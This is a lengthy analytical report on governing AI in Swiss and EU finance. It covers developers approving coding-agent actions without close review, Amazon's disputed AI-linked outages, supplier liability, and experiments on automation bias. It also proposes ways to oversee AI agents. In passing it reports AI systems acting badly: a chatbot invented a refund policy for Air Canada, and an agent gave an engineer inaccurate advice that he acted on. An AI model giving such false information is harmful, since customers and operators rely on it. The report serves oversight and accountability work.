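Besides writing code, a coding agent runs commands, reads files and installs other people's software, and it often asks the developer for permission. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use such agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

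This is a gap in the process for the payment change. A command that deletes a file or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code, so the reviewer and the change manager would be unable to detect it. Only the developer sees the request for permission, and developers who are diligent about code evidently don't always check these requests carefully.

Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without a close look more often than those who didn't, which is surprising if awareness makes people careful. Heavy users may both see more incidents and grow tired of the approval prompts, but a survey at one point in time cannot establish this. The answers are also self-reported, and the sample is not representative. The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific, and kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates,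 bots, people who answered too fast and other unreliable entries.

A warning in a training course is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. Separate environments are more promising, because an agent that cannot reach production can't damage it, even if someone approves its commands carelessly. DORA's standard also normally allows only anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised production data in test environments, which limits what an agent could leak.

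#### Is the code itself worse?

None of these studies measures how many faults in AI-written code reach customers. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people using an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. They also cite a study in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought the tools had made them faster.

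Both experiments used tools far weaker than today's agents, so their results are weak evidence of the quality or speed of current AI-written code. People in both experiments also misjudged their own work, and that problem may have persisted. A bank that asks its developers whether the agents are safe is relying on the same kind of judgement. It would do better to count the faults in its own code and compare changes written mostly by agents with similar changes written mostly by people. It can do that only if its commits show which changes were written mostly by agents.

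### Sign-off rules and Amazon's disputed example

Some open-source projects have policies on AI-assisted contributions. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), these policies generally permit AI help but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. Projects that adopted them saw more disclosure and longer review discussions, but this may be because projects that care about review are more likely to adopt a policy.

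The best-known corporate example is disputed. In March 2026, four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website within a week, and one of them locked shoppers out of checkout, account information and prices for six hours. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that these engineers do not need such approval.

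*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the documents behind the story. According to the Financial Times, a paper for an internal meeting first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but a later version left this out. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, wrote in a note reported by CNBC that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. So Amazon apparently planned some extra scrutiny, but the strict rule that many outlets reported is not a safe precedent for a bank.

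Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". In a separate statement, Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. The two statements are consistent only if acting on an agent's bad advice counts as ordinary human error.

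That is a reasonable way to count it for accountability, because the engineer decided to act and Amazon ran the systems that let the mistake spread. It is less helpful for prevention, because a sign-off rule limited to AI-written code would not have caught a change that a person made on an AI's advice. DORA's rules would have applied to that change like any other. A bank that writes its own sign-off rule should likewise base the extra approval on what a change could break, not on who wrote it. A rule based on who wrote the code would also give developers a reason to keep quiet about using AI.

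In an earlier dispute, the Financial Times blamed Amazon's coding tool Kiro for an interruption at the company's cloud division in December 2025. Amazon replied that the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions and that the cause was "user error — specifically misconfigured access controls", as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*. Better limits on access would have helped on either account.

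### Can human review keep pace?

Critics of mandatory sign-off argue that it is unworkable given the volume of code that agents produce. If a careful reviewer gets through 300 lines an hour and an agent writes 5,000 lines a day, one agent creates almost 17 hours of reading a day. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) cites research showing that review already took up 10–15% of developers' time before agents became common. A bank that insists on line-by-line reading will either lose most of the benefit of its agents or end up with reviewers who skim the code and approve it.

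According to Inside IT, FINMA has observed that the newest AI models find weaknesses in banks' systems much faster, so banks also need far more patches than before. If a patch waits two weeks for a reviewer, the weakness stays open for those two weeks. DORA's standard allows emergency changes, but the bank must document, reassess and approve them afterwards, so if half of all changes become emergencies, the review backlog just moves to after the changes are made.

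People usually reply that tests, staged release and risk-based review can do some of the checking. Each helps with the payment change, but none would be enough alone.

Tests are fast and repeat the same checks reliably, but they check only what their author thought of. When the same agent writes the code and the tests, a misunderstanding can end up in both, as it did with the lost confirmation. A person who knows payments should therefore list the failures to simulate, because ten minutes on that list may be more useful than an afternoon of reading code. An agent can then write the tests.

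In a staged release, the bank first applies the change to a small share of payments and monitors the results. Suppose it handles 200,000 payments a day and loses the confirmation for one in a thousand. Releasing the flawed code everywhere would cause about 200 double payments on the first day, while releasing it to 1% of payments would cause about two. With so few expected, there is roughly a one-in-seven chance that the first day passes without a double payment and everyone concludes that the code is fine. The bank would therefore need to wait several days before widening the release. A staged release reveals very little about code that runs only at the end of the year.

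Risk-based review means reading some code closely and other code hardly at all. DORA's standard supports this for testing, which must match how critical a system is. It is stricter about approval, because Article 17 covers all changes. The bank can vary how much an approver looks at, or approve a class of harmless changes in advance, but it can't exempt any of its software from the process. For the payment change, a sensible rule would have a person read the forty lines that create and send orders, and leave the screen layout to automated checks.

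Developers seem to want something similar. Wu and colleagues asked them what would make them give agents more autonomy, and in more than half of the answers developers wanted agents to be bounded, observable or reversible. In a bank, these correspond to access limits, logs and a fall-back plan, which DORA's standard already requires. The same paper cites usage records from the coding tool Claude Code, which show that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They appear to have stopped checking each step and instead watch for problems.

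This reply is convincing for most code, but less so where a fault is rare, expensive or hard to reverse. A bank should still pay someone to read that code. If nobody at the bank has read the payment routine, nobody can repair it when it fails without asking an agent to explain it, and whoever approves the repair will be relying on that explanation. For each critical part of its software, the bank should be able to name at least one employee who understands it well enough to say whether the agent is wrong.

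## Can a firm pass responsibility or liability to its AI supplier?

A firm can hand work to an AI supplier and sometimes recover money from it, but the firm must still answer to its supervisor. If a supplier's model caused the Konstanz refusal, FINMA would question the Zurich bank. Contract and liability law determine whether the supplier must reimburse the bank and whether anyone must compensate the applicant. This distinction affects most Swiss financial firms that use AI, because they rely on outside suppliers.

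### The bank still answers to the supervisor

FINMA's *Circular 2018/3 Outsourcing* (2017) covers banks, insurers, securities firms and fund managers. It defines outsourcing as having a provider independently perform, on an ongoing basis, all or part of a function that is significant to the firm's business. A function is significant if it materially affects compliance with financial market law. Firms have to judge this case by case, but CapLaw (2018), a Swiss legal journal, reports that FINMA gave one clear example, in which a provider has access to client-identifying data on a mass scale. Using a vendor that hosts the credit model and receives every applicant's payslip would probably count as outsourcing. A bank that runs purchased software on its own servers usually isn't outsourcing, but its general risk management duties still cover the model.

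A firm that outsources a function "remains accountable to FINMA" as if it performed the function itself, according to FINMA (2017). *Part 22* (2024), a commentary by the law firm VISCHER on FINMA's AI expectations, adds that the person in charge of a decision cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the IT department or the supplier if the AI was defective.

A firm must keep some functions in-house, including strategic decisions and decisions to begin or end a business relationship. In lending, a bank has arguably outsourced such a decision if the vendor's model rejects new customers using a cut-off score that the vendor chose. That risk is lower if the bank sets the cut-off and can override the result.

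The firm must also keep an inventory of outsourced functions, showing the provider, its subcontractors and who is responsible inside the firm. KPMG's English translation of the circular uses the terms "person responsible" and "process owner", while FINMA's own English version refers to a responsible "unit". A bank that reads only KPMG's version could conclude that FINMA requires a named individual, which FINMA's wording does not support.

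DORA applies the same rule to financial firms in the EU. Under Article 28, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 28 DORA*, firms that use outside ICT services "at all times, remain fully responsible" for their duties under DORA and financial services law. Suppliers sometimes resist the resulting contract terms. One technology company questioned them because it was already subject to NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law. EIOPA answered that DORA takes precedence for financial firms, which cannot delegate their duties under it.

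### What the contract has to secure

Even a careful bank may not know that software it has bought contains AI, a problem FINMA found at some firms. For example, a vendor might add a language model to the bank's document software in a routine update. The contract should therefore require the vendor to declare any AI in the product and give notice before adding more.

| The bank needs | What the rules require | What to agree for the credit model |
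|---|---|---|
| Information | Circular: a provider that FINMA doesn't supervise must promise to give FINMA what it needs for supervision | Which data and methods the model uses, its test results and its known weaknesses |
| Audit rights | Circular: the bank, its audit firm and FINMA may inspect everything about the function at any time. DORA: unrestricted access and audit for critical or important functions | The right to run the bank's own test cases, such as monthly and annual salaries |
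| Control over subcontractors | Circular: early notice of new ones, and a chance to leave | The name of any company whose language model the vendor uses |
| Notice of model changes | Circular: no express rule. DORA: notice of developments that could materially affect agreed service levels, for critical or important functions | Notice of each new version, time to test it, and use of the old one meanwhile |
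| Exit | Circular: orderly transfer to another provider or back to the bank. DORA: an exit strategy and a transition period, for critical or important functions | Export of logs and past scores, and enough staff to decide manually |

The rules are weakest on model changes. If the vendor switches to another company's language model, this may count as replacing a subcontractor under the circular. Moving to a new version from the same company does not, although it could change the scores just as much. The notice required by DORA depends on the service levels in the contract. If these cover only availability, a model that is available 99.9% of the time would meet them even if it misread foreign payslips. The bank should include accuracy in the service levels, because otherwise it may not know when to repeat the tests that FINMA expects after a change.

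Audit rights are also of limited use. The circular lets a provider's own auditors carry out the audit if they are qualified, which suits a large cloud company with thousands of customers. But a report on data centre security won't show how a credit model handles income, so the right to run test cases on the model matters more.

Leaving a supplier becomes difficult when many firms depend on it. Inside IT reports FINMA's warning that an incident at one important provider could quickly affect several institutions. If they all looked for a replacement at once, a contractual right to leave would help little. Some may not know that they share a supplier. SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss financial watchdog flags liquidity and outsourcing risk* (2023) reported that FINMA saw a need to catch up on identifying entire supply chains.

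### What suppliers promise to pay

According to finews.ch's *Wer trägt das Risiko der KI-Lieferkette?* (2026), many financial firms have tested AI successfully but are slow to put it into operation, and the contract is an often underestimated reason.

Large AI suppliers offer to cover some claims against their customers. Levis (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Verletzungen der Rechte Dritter*, examines OpenAI's "Copyright Shield" and a similar promise from Microsoft. These promises cover intellectual property claims, such as a newspaper's claim that a chatbot's text copies its articles, but not claims over a wrongly refused loan. A customer can lose the protection by entering protected material, changing the output or failing to take technical precautions that the supplier lists.

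Large technology companies rarely change their standard terms, so Levis sees more room to negotiate with smaller vendors that adapt a model for banks. But the bank then has no contract with the model's original supplier, so it must get the vendor to pass on its rights against that supplier.

Vendors also commonly cap what they will pay. Suppose the cap is one year's fees, CHF 120,000, and a faulty update leads the bank to lend CHF 2 million that customers never repay. The bank then bears at least CHF 1.88 million. Under Article 100 of the Code of Obligations, Switzerland's main statute on contracts and liability, the cap is void if the vendor acted with intent or gross negligence. The bank would have to litigate whether the vendor did so, and vendors' standard contracts are often subject to foreign law.

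### When a user becomes the provider

Under the EU AI Act, a bank can also acquire a supplier's duties. Article 25, which applies from December 2027, treats a deployer as the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- **Rebranding.** It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. The parties may allocate the duties differently by contract.
- **Substantial modification.** It changes a high-risk system in a way that the original provider did not plan for and that affects the system's compliance or purpose.
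- **Repurposing.** It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Repurposing is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose the Zurich bank licenses a general chatbot for drafting letters, under terms that forbid credit decisions. The lending team writes a one-page instruction telling the chatbot to read an applicant's payslip and bank statements and return a score from 0 to 100. Nobody changes the chatbot's code. If the AI Act covers the bank, the consequences are as follows:

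1. The chatbot was not high-risk when it drafted letters. It now evaluates individuals' creditworthiness, a use listed in Annex III.
2. The exemption for narrow and preparatory tasks is unavailable because scoring applicants is profiling.
3. The bank becomes the provider of the scoring system and remains its deployer.
4. The bank must therefore manage the system's risks, document how it works, design it for human oversight and run a quality management system. Before using it, the bank must also assess whether it meets the Act's requirements and register it.
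5. The chatbot's supplier is no longer the provider of this particular system. It would normally have to cooperate and share information, but it need not hand over documentation if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A ban on credit decisions probably does so.

The bank would then have to document a system whose training data it cannot examine, so the team should settle this before it writes the instruction. The outcome is less clear if one officer tries such an instruction once, against the bank's policy. But if managers know the whole team uses one, the bank can hardly deny that it has changed the chatbot's purpose.

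### Who compensates the applicant under Swiss law?

Suppose the Konstanz applicant borrows EUR 20,000 from another lender for four years, at 9% instead of the 6% that the Zurich bank would have charged. The mistake costs her about EUR 1,340 in extra interest. This loss is purely financial, with no injury or property damage, and liability law compensates such losses only in limited cases.

If Swiss law governs the rejected loan applicant's claim, a contract would help her, because under Article 97 of the Code of Obligations a party that breaches a contract must pay damages unless it proves that it was not at fault. But she never got a contract, and a bank is generally free to refuse a loan. She must therefore prove loss, unlawfulness, causation and fault under Article 41. A purely financial loss is unlawful only if the bank broke a rule meant to protect people from that kind of loss.

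Her best argument probably comes from data protection law. The FADP requires the bank to make sure personal data is accurate, and a breach can entitle her to damages for a violation of her personality rights. She would still have to show that the bank was at fault and would otherwise have lent to her. If the bank has told her that the model would have recommended approval at EUR 54,000 a year, she already has good evidence that it would have lent.

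Swiss procedure gives her some help with the rest. According to the Federal Office of Justice's legal analysis of AI, *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), a court can order the bank to produce precisely identified documents, but not to open its files to a general search. Where strict proof of causation is by its nature impossible or unreasonable, she only has to show a predominant probability.

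#### Employees and directors

Article 55 makes an employer liable for harm that its staff unlawfully cause at work, even without a contract. The employer can avoid liability by proving that it took all due care to prevent the harm, including organising the work properly. The Zurich bank would struggle to prove this, because it gave the credit officer a screen that showed only a score. But Article 55 does not remove the problem of purely financial loss, and it does not normally cover an independent vendor's staff.

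If the bank has to pay, it could try to recover the money from the officer. Article 321e makes employees liable to their employer for careless work, but takes into account their training and the risks of the job. An officer who followed the bank's procedure is unlikely to have to reimburse the bank.

In addition to any measures by FINMA, directors and managers face claims under Article 754 for losses they cause by intentionally or negligently breaching their duties. The company, its shareholders and its creditors can sue, so this rule is of little use to the applicant. It matters more if the board approves a vendor's lending model without asking for test results and the bank then loses millions on bad loans. Swiss courts are reluctant to second-guess a business decision that directors prepared properly and took without a conflict of interest. A record of what the directors asked the vendor,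 and what it answered, would be their best defence.

#### Is AI like a human helper?

Under Article 101, a party that uses helpers ("auxiliary persons") to perform a contract is liable for harm they cause in doing so. If a vendor's clerk types the wrong amount into an existing customer's payment order, the bank cannot defend itself by saying it chose the vendor carefully. Swiss lawyers disagree about whether the same rule should apply when AI makes the mistake.

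The argument for treating AI like a helper is that Article 97 might let the bank escape liability too easily. A bank that had tested and monitored its payment software could argue that it was not at fault, and the customer might get nothing. The bank would have been liable for the same error by a human clerk, so customers would lose protection when a bank replaced its clerks with software.

The Bundesamt für Justiz doubts that this gap exists, because using AI for a particular task can itself be careless. It regards AI, which has no legal personality, as a technical aid whose risks fall on the party using it. It warns that a hasty analogy with helpers could create new gaps. One possible gap is that the code generally lets parties exclude liability for helpers more freely than for their own fault, although licensed businesses can exclude liability for helpers only for slight negligence.

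The disagreement matters mainly when a bank has been careful and its AI still fails. Suppose the AI misread a customer's salary because nobody at the bank had tested whether it confused monthly and annual figures. The disagreement would make little difference to that customer, because the bank was itself at fault. On either view, the customer can sue the bank without showing which supplier caused the error.

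### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) reports that the German bill had its first reading on 4 March and was due to take effect on 9 December. The bill covers AI systems but not mere source code, according to *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a presentation by the German medical technology association BVMed.

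The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question.
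- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

The court can also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows they are likely. Manufacturers can rebut all these presumptions.

A bank could itself be liable as a manufacturer if it offers a savings app under its own name. If a faulty update deleted a customer's family photos, the customer could claim for the lost data. The bank cannot exclude this liability in its terms, although it may be able to recover any compensation it pays from the app's developer.

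#### Why it helps little with a refused loan

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. According to its recitals, purely financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves create liability under it.

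The extra interest charged to the Konstanz applicant is a purely financial loss. The bank used her data for its business, and her own payslip remained intact, which weakens any argument that turning a monthly salary into an annual one "corrupted" her data. A bank that only uses a vendor's model is also not its manufacturer. Where the GDPR applies, she would do better to rely on Article 82, which provides compensation for financial and other harm caused by a breach of data protection rules.

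The Bundesamt für Justiz describes another EU proposal that might have helped her more, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a user had breached its duties on input data, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the system's output. The applicant would still have had to prove fault, and national law would have determined whether she could recover a purely financial loss. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it later that year.

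#### Swiss product liability

The new directive does not bind Switzerland, whose Product Liability Act largely follows the EU's 1985 directive. Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers software that is not part of a physical product, and the Federal Supreme Court had not ruled on this by August 2024. Even if the act does cover such software, it applies to personal injury and property damage, so it would not cover the refused loan. The trade association HANDELSVERBAND.swiss (2026) supports a parliamentary initiative to change the act's definition of a producer, but the initiative is aimed at online platforms.

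### When a chatbot makes a promise

Courts have had less difficulty holding firms liable when their AI gave customers false information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot said a bereaved customer could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused the refund. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, found the airline negligent and awarded CAD 650.88 in damages. This loss was also purely financial, but the customer had relied on information on the airline's website.

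The Swiss law firm MME (2026) reports a similar ruling by a German Higher Regional Court. The court held that, under unfair competition law, a firm bears the risk that its website chatbot invents information. MME suggests that the principle may extend to data protection and consumer law, but the court did not decide that. Neither ruling binds a Swiss court.

Swiss contract law could lead to a similar result. A statement binds a firm if the other party could in good faith take it to mean that the firm intends to be bound, and firms already make contracts through highly automated software. If the Zurich bank's chatbot tells a customer that the bank will waive a CHF 40 fee, the bank may well have to do so. A chatbot's promise of a consumer loan is different, because Swiss law requires such contracts to be in writing.

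## Does human review catch AI errors?

Recent experiments suggest that people reviewing AI output are good at spotting a wrong fact if they can compare it with the right one, but much worse at noticing that a model has ignored something important. Biased recommendations can also sway them, even after a warning.

The rules on human review and oversight depend on a competent person noticing a wrong output and correcting it. If the credit officer in Zurich cannot do that, the applicant in Konstanz gains little from the officer's review.

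### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer and to overlook, or not look for, information that contradicts it. A credit officer shows this bias if she accepts a computer's recommendation when she would have decided differently from the same file alone.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reviews research on how people check AI output, including a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. Time pressure can worsen this bias towards accepting the AI's suggestions.

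People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Automation bias is hard to prove in a particular case because, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, calling a decision biased requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. A misread salary can be checked against the payslip, but two careful officers might disagree about an applicant with an irregular income. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove the bias.

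### The Joint Research Centre's lending and hiring experiment

The experiment closest to the Konstanz refusal comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Its full report is Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). An earlier conference paper by the same team, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the design in three steps:

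1. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. To simulate work, they added up numbers for five minutes. To simulate a loan, they received money, which tripled, and chose how much to pay back.
2. The researchers trained AI models to predict these results from personal characteristics. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out.
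3. That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. They earned more if the applicant they chose did well.

The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how the AI had graded each characteristic. These reviewers therefore had more information than the officer in Zurich.

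The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the advice changed whom people chose. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. A bank that only counted overrides would have seen plenty of independent judgement in this group and missed the shift.

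The overrides didn't make the choices more accurate either. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. The study did not test the models on separate data, so this result may overstate the AI's advantage, but it is still a reason not to treat every override as a correction.

In follow-up interviews, participants said that they represented their employer's point of view and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model. A bank therefore can't rely on its officers' consciences to ensure fairness, and has to tell them which reasons justify an override.

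The stakes were a few euros and the loans were imaginary, so officers may behave differently when a real customer and their own job are involved.

### Bias that no single file reveals

People followed AI much more closely in an American hiring experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people completed 1,526 scenarios. Each scenario gave them four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. The researchers made sure the CVs were similarly good, and used names and memberships to signal the candidates' race. They simulated the AI recommendations.

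Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, whether White or non-White, participants chose that group up to 90% of the time. Experience of hiring or of AI made no difference, and some participants followed the bias even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

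One measure that helped was having some participants first take an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures unconscious associations, here between race and social status. This raised their selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype by up to 13%.

The study's design may explain why people followed this AI so closely. Because the CVs were equally good, nothing in them contradicted the recommendation. Each choice was defensible by itself, so the bias was visible only across many choices.

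A credit officer who sees one file at a time is likewise unlikely to notice if the Zurich bank's model refuses too many people with foreign payslips. Someone who compares refusal rates across all applicants could find the problem in an afternoon.

### Errors that people do catch

The most encouraging evidence comes from the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 British adults to judge five credit decisions made with the help of an algorithm. Two decisions were correct and three were wrong. Participants imagined they were the applicant and accepted or challenged each decision.

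The researchers gave different groups different explanations. One group saw all the data available to the algorithm. Another saw the factors the algorithm used, how important they were and the exact rule it applied. The table shows how many people in each group challenged the wrong decisions:

| What was wrong | Group shown all the data | Group shown factors and exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm used incorrect data about the applicant | 92% | 93% |
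| It relied too heavily on one factor | 77% | 59% |
| It ignored relevant factors, including an income of £280,000 | 51% | 31% |

More explanation made people worse at finding flaws in the algorithm's reasoning. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it rather than whether it made sense. The same people were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision.

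The Konstanz error belongs in the first row of the table. An officer who saw the payslip next to the model's income figure would have had a good chance of catching it. If the model had instead left out her savings, the officer might well have let the refusal stand.

Several conditions made the task easier than a credit officer's job. Participants knew the applicant's true details, were warned that the algorithm could make mistakes, and earned money for correct answers. They judged only five cases, three of which contained errors. A credit officer may read hundreds of correct files between two with errors, and the EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when errors are rare. However, the participants were consumers, not trained reviewers, so professionals might do better on the harder errors.

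#### False alarms

Reviewers also object to correct decisions. In the group that saw all the data, about 6% of participants challenged a correct refusal. Because most refusals in a working system are correct, even a low rate can produce many mistaken challenges.

Suppose the Zurich bank refuses 10,000 applications a year, and 200 of those refusals rest on wrong data. At the rates in the British experiment, reviewers would catch 184 of the 200. They would also challenge 588 of the 9,800 sound refusals, or about three for every real error. The bank should therefore re-examine a refusal when a reviewer objects, rather than reverse it automatically.

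### Can a reviewer make matters worse?

Ben Green, who researches algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight these policies expect. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms, because a reviewer makes a system look safe without fixing it. Vendors and agencies can then avoid accountability, and front-line staff take the blame.

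In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2016) describes what happens to such staff, drawing on accidents involving complex automated systems and media coverage of them. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they could hardly control, which protects the system's reputation. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

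Both problems could follow from the Konstanz refusal. When the applicant complains, the bank's log shows that a particular officer clicked "confirm". Her manager blames human error and sends her on a course, even though her screen never showed the payslip and the model goes on misreading salaries.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, an example the EDPS uses, shows this on a larger scale. From 2016 to 2019, an automated system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many did not check them properly, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

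Green proposes institutional oversight as a remedy. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and the public would then review and approve the plan. A bank's credit model will never need public approval, but the demand for evidence applies just as well to a bank. If the bank relies on its reviewers to justify a risky model, it should first find out how many errors they catch. The EU's draft rules for medicines manufacturers are similar when a reviewer makes up for limited testing.

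### The case for keeping a reviewer

Supporters of human oversight reply that poor results often reflect poor conditions, which a firm can change. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes dividing the work between three groups. Its example is a hiring system that transcribes interviews and then evaluates the applicants, but transcribes some people less accurately than others:

- Real-time overseers handle individual applicants, and can ignore the AI's evaluation and judge the person themselves.
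- Systemic overseers watch the system as a whole, and can warn the others or stop the evaluation.
- Compliance overseers can also stop it, and suggest how to fix unfair results.

This arrangement assigns the problem of patterns to people who can see them, as the hiring experiment suggests a firm should. But it is a proposal and does not show that such teams catch more errors.

Green accepts that better design may improve review somewhat, so the disagreement is mostly about the burden of proof. Green wants evidence that review works before anyone relies on it, while many rules are based on the assumption that the reviewer will cope.

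The other main reply is that a named person gives the customer someone to appeal to. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that discussions of oversight focus too much on the reviewer, when it also matters whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision.

This argument is strong in the loan case because the applicant knows what she earns. Participants in the British experiment were in her position, and more than 90% noticed wrong data. Her appeal would give the bank information the officer lacked and a specific reason to doubt the model.

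Appeals miss some errors too, because the applicant can't challenge a figure the bank never shows her, and she can't tell from her own refusal that the model treats a whole group badly. An appeal can correct an error only if the person who hears it can reverse the decision. Ideally, that person isn't the officer who confirmed the refusal, who may be inclined to defend it.

### What helps reviewers find errors

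The EDPS followed its 2025 paper with a self-assessment for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). Neither document binds banks or interprets the law, but most of their measures would suit a bank. Much of the research behind these measures comes from medicine, aviation and security screening, so a bank should test the measures on its own files.

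#### Evidence before the recommendation

The officer could read the payslip and record a provisional view before the score appears. The EDPS reports that some radiologists work this way, and that it can reduce automation bias. The bank would learn how often officers change their minds after seeing the score, and whether those changes improve the decisions. This takes longer, so it suits decisions that can wait a few minutes.

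#### Planted errors

At airports, software adds fictional weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows screeners whether they found them. The Zurich bank could do the same with invented applications, including some in which a monthly salary is recorded as an annual one. It would have to keep these applications separate from real customers' files.

Planted errors partly solve the problem of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe, because the bank knows the right answer in advance. But the bank needs to plant enough of them. If officers find 14 out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The tests should also include difficult errors, such as a model that ignores savings, because a test with only obvious mistakes would overstate how well officers catch errors.

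#### Workload limits

The EDPS checklist covers whether operators have a maximum workload per shift and are free of other tasks while reviewing, and it suggests rotating them between tasks. If reading a loan file properly takes six minutes, an officer can read at most 70 in seven hours without a break. A bank that expects 150 a day makes it impossible for the officer to read every file properly.

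#### Authority to refuse

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS some local managers discouraged or prohibited this, and workloads were excessive. The checklist therefore includes a power to override, written into the job description, and a formal right to stop the whole system without reprisal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding should not harm employees' careers where an employer measures staff by throughput.

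#### Training, explanations and second reviewers

Training should include real examples of the system's errors. The EDPS cites research showing that direct experience of failures can reduce automation bias. A general warning had little effect on the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

Explanations are less dependable. A 2021 study, which the EDPS also cites, tested 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants and found that simple explanations attached to wrong recommendations made their choices less accurate. This fits the British results on credit. A bank should check whether an explanation helps officers find errors, not just whether they like it.

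A second reviewer can help with important decisions. The EDPS says that two people are less likely to influence each other if they judge a case separately than if one checks the other's work. But they may still make the same mistake if both start from the same score.

In its checklist, the EDPS also says that a firm should not put a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS thinks the firm should presume the process is automated and design its oversight accordingly.

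### What changes when an AI agent acts

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that companies automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check the machine's work. AI agents have made this problem more acute. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot verify each step in real time and can only judge more generally whether the results are acceptable.

Agents act faster and more often than a credit model that produces one score per applicant. FINMA is examining when a person should review their actions, and the Financial Stability Board considers constant real-time supervision impractical. Banks can choose between three forms of review, or combine them:

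| Form of review | What it can catch | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | A single action that is clearly wrong, before it takes effect | Problems that appear only across several actions; almost anything, once people approve without reading |
| A person approves actions above a threshold | Large, unusual or uncertain actions, before they take effect | Many small errors; serious errors that the system makes with confidence |
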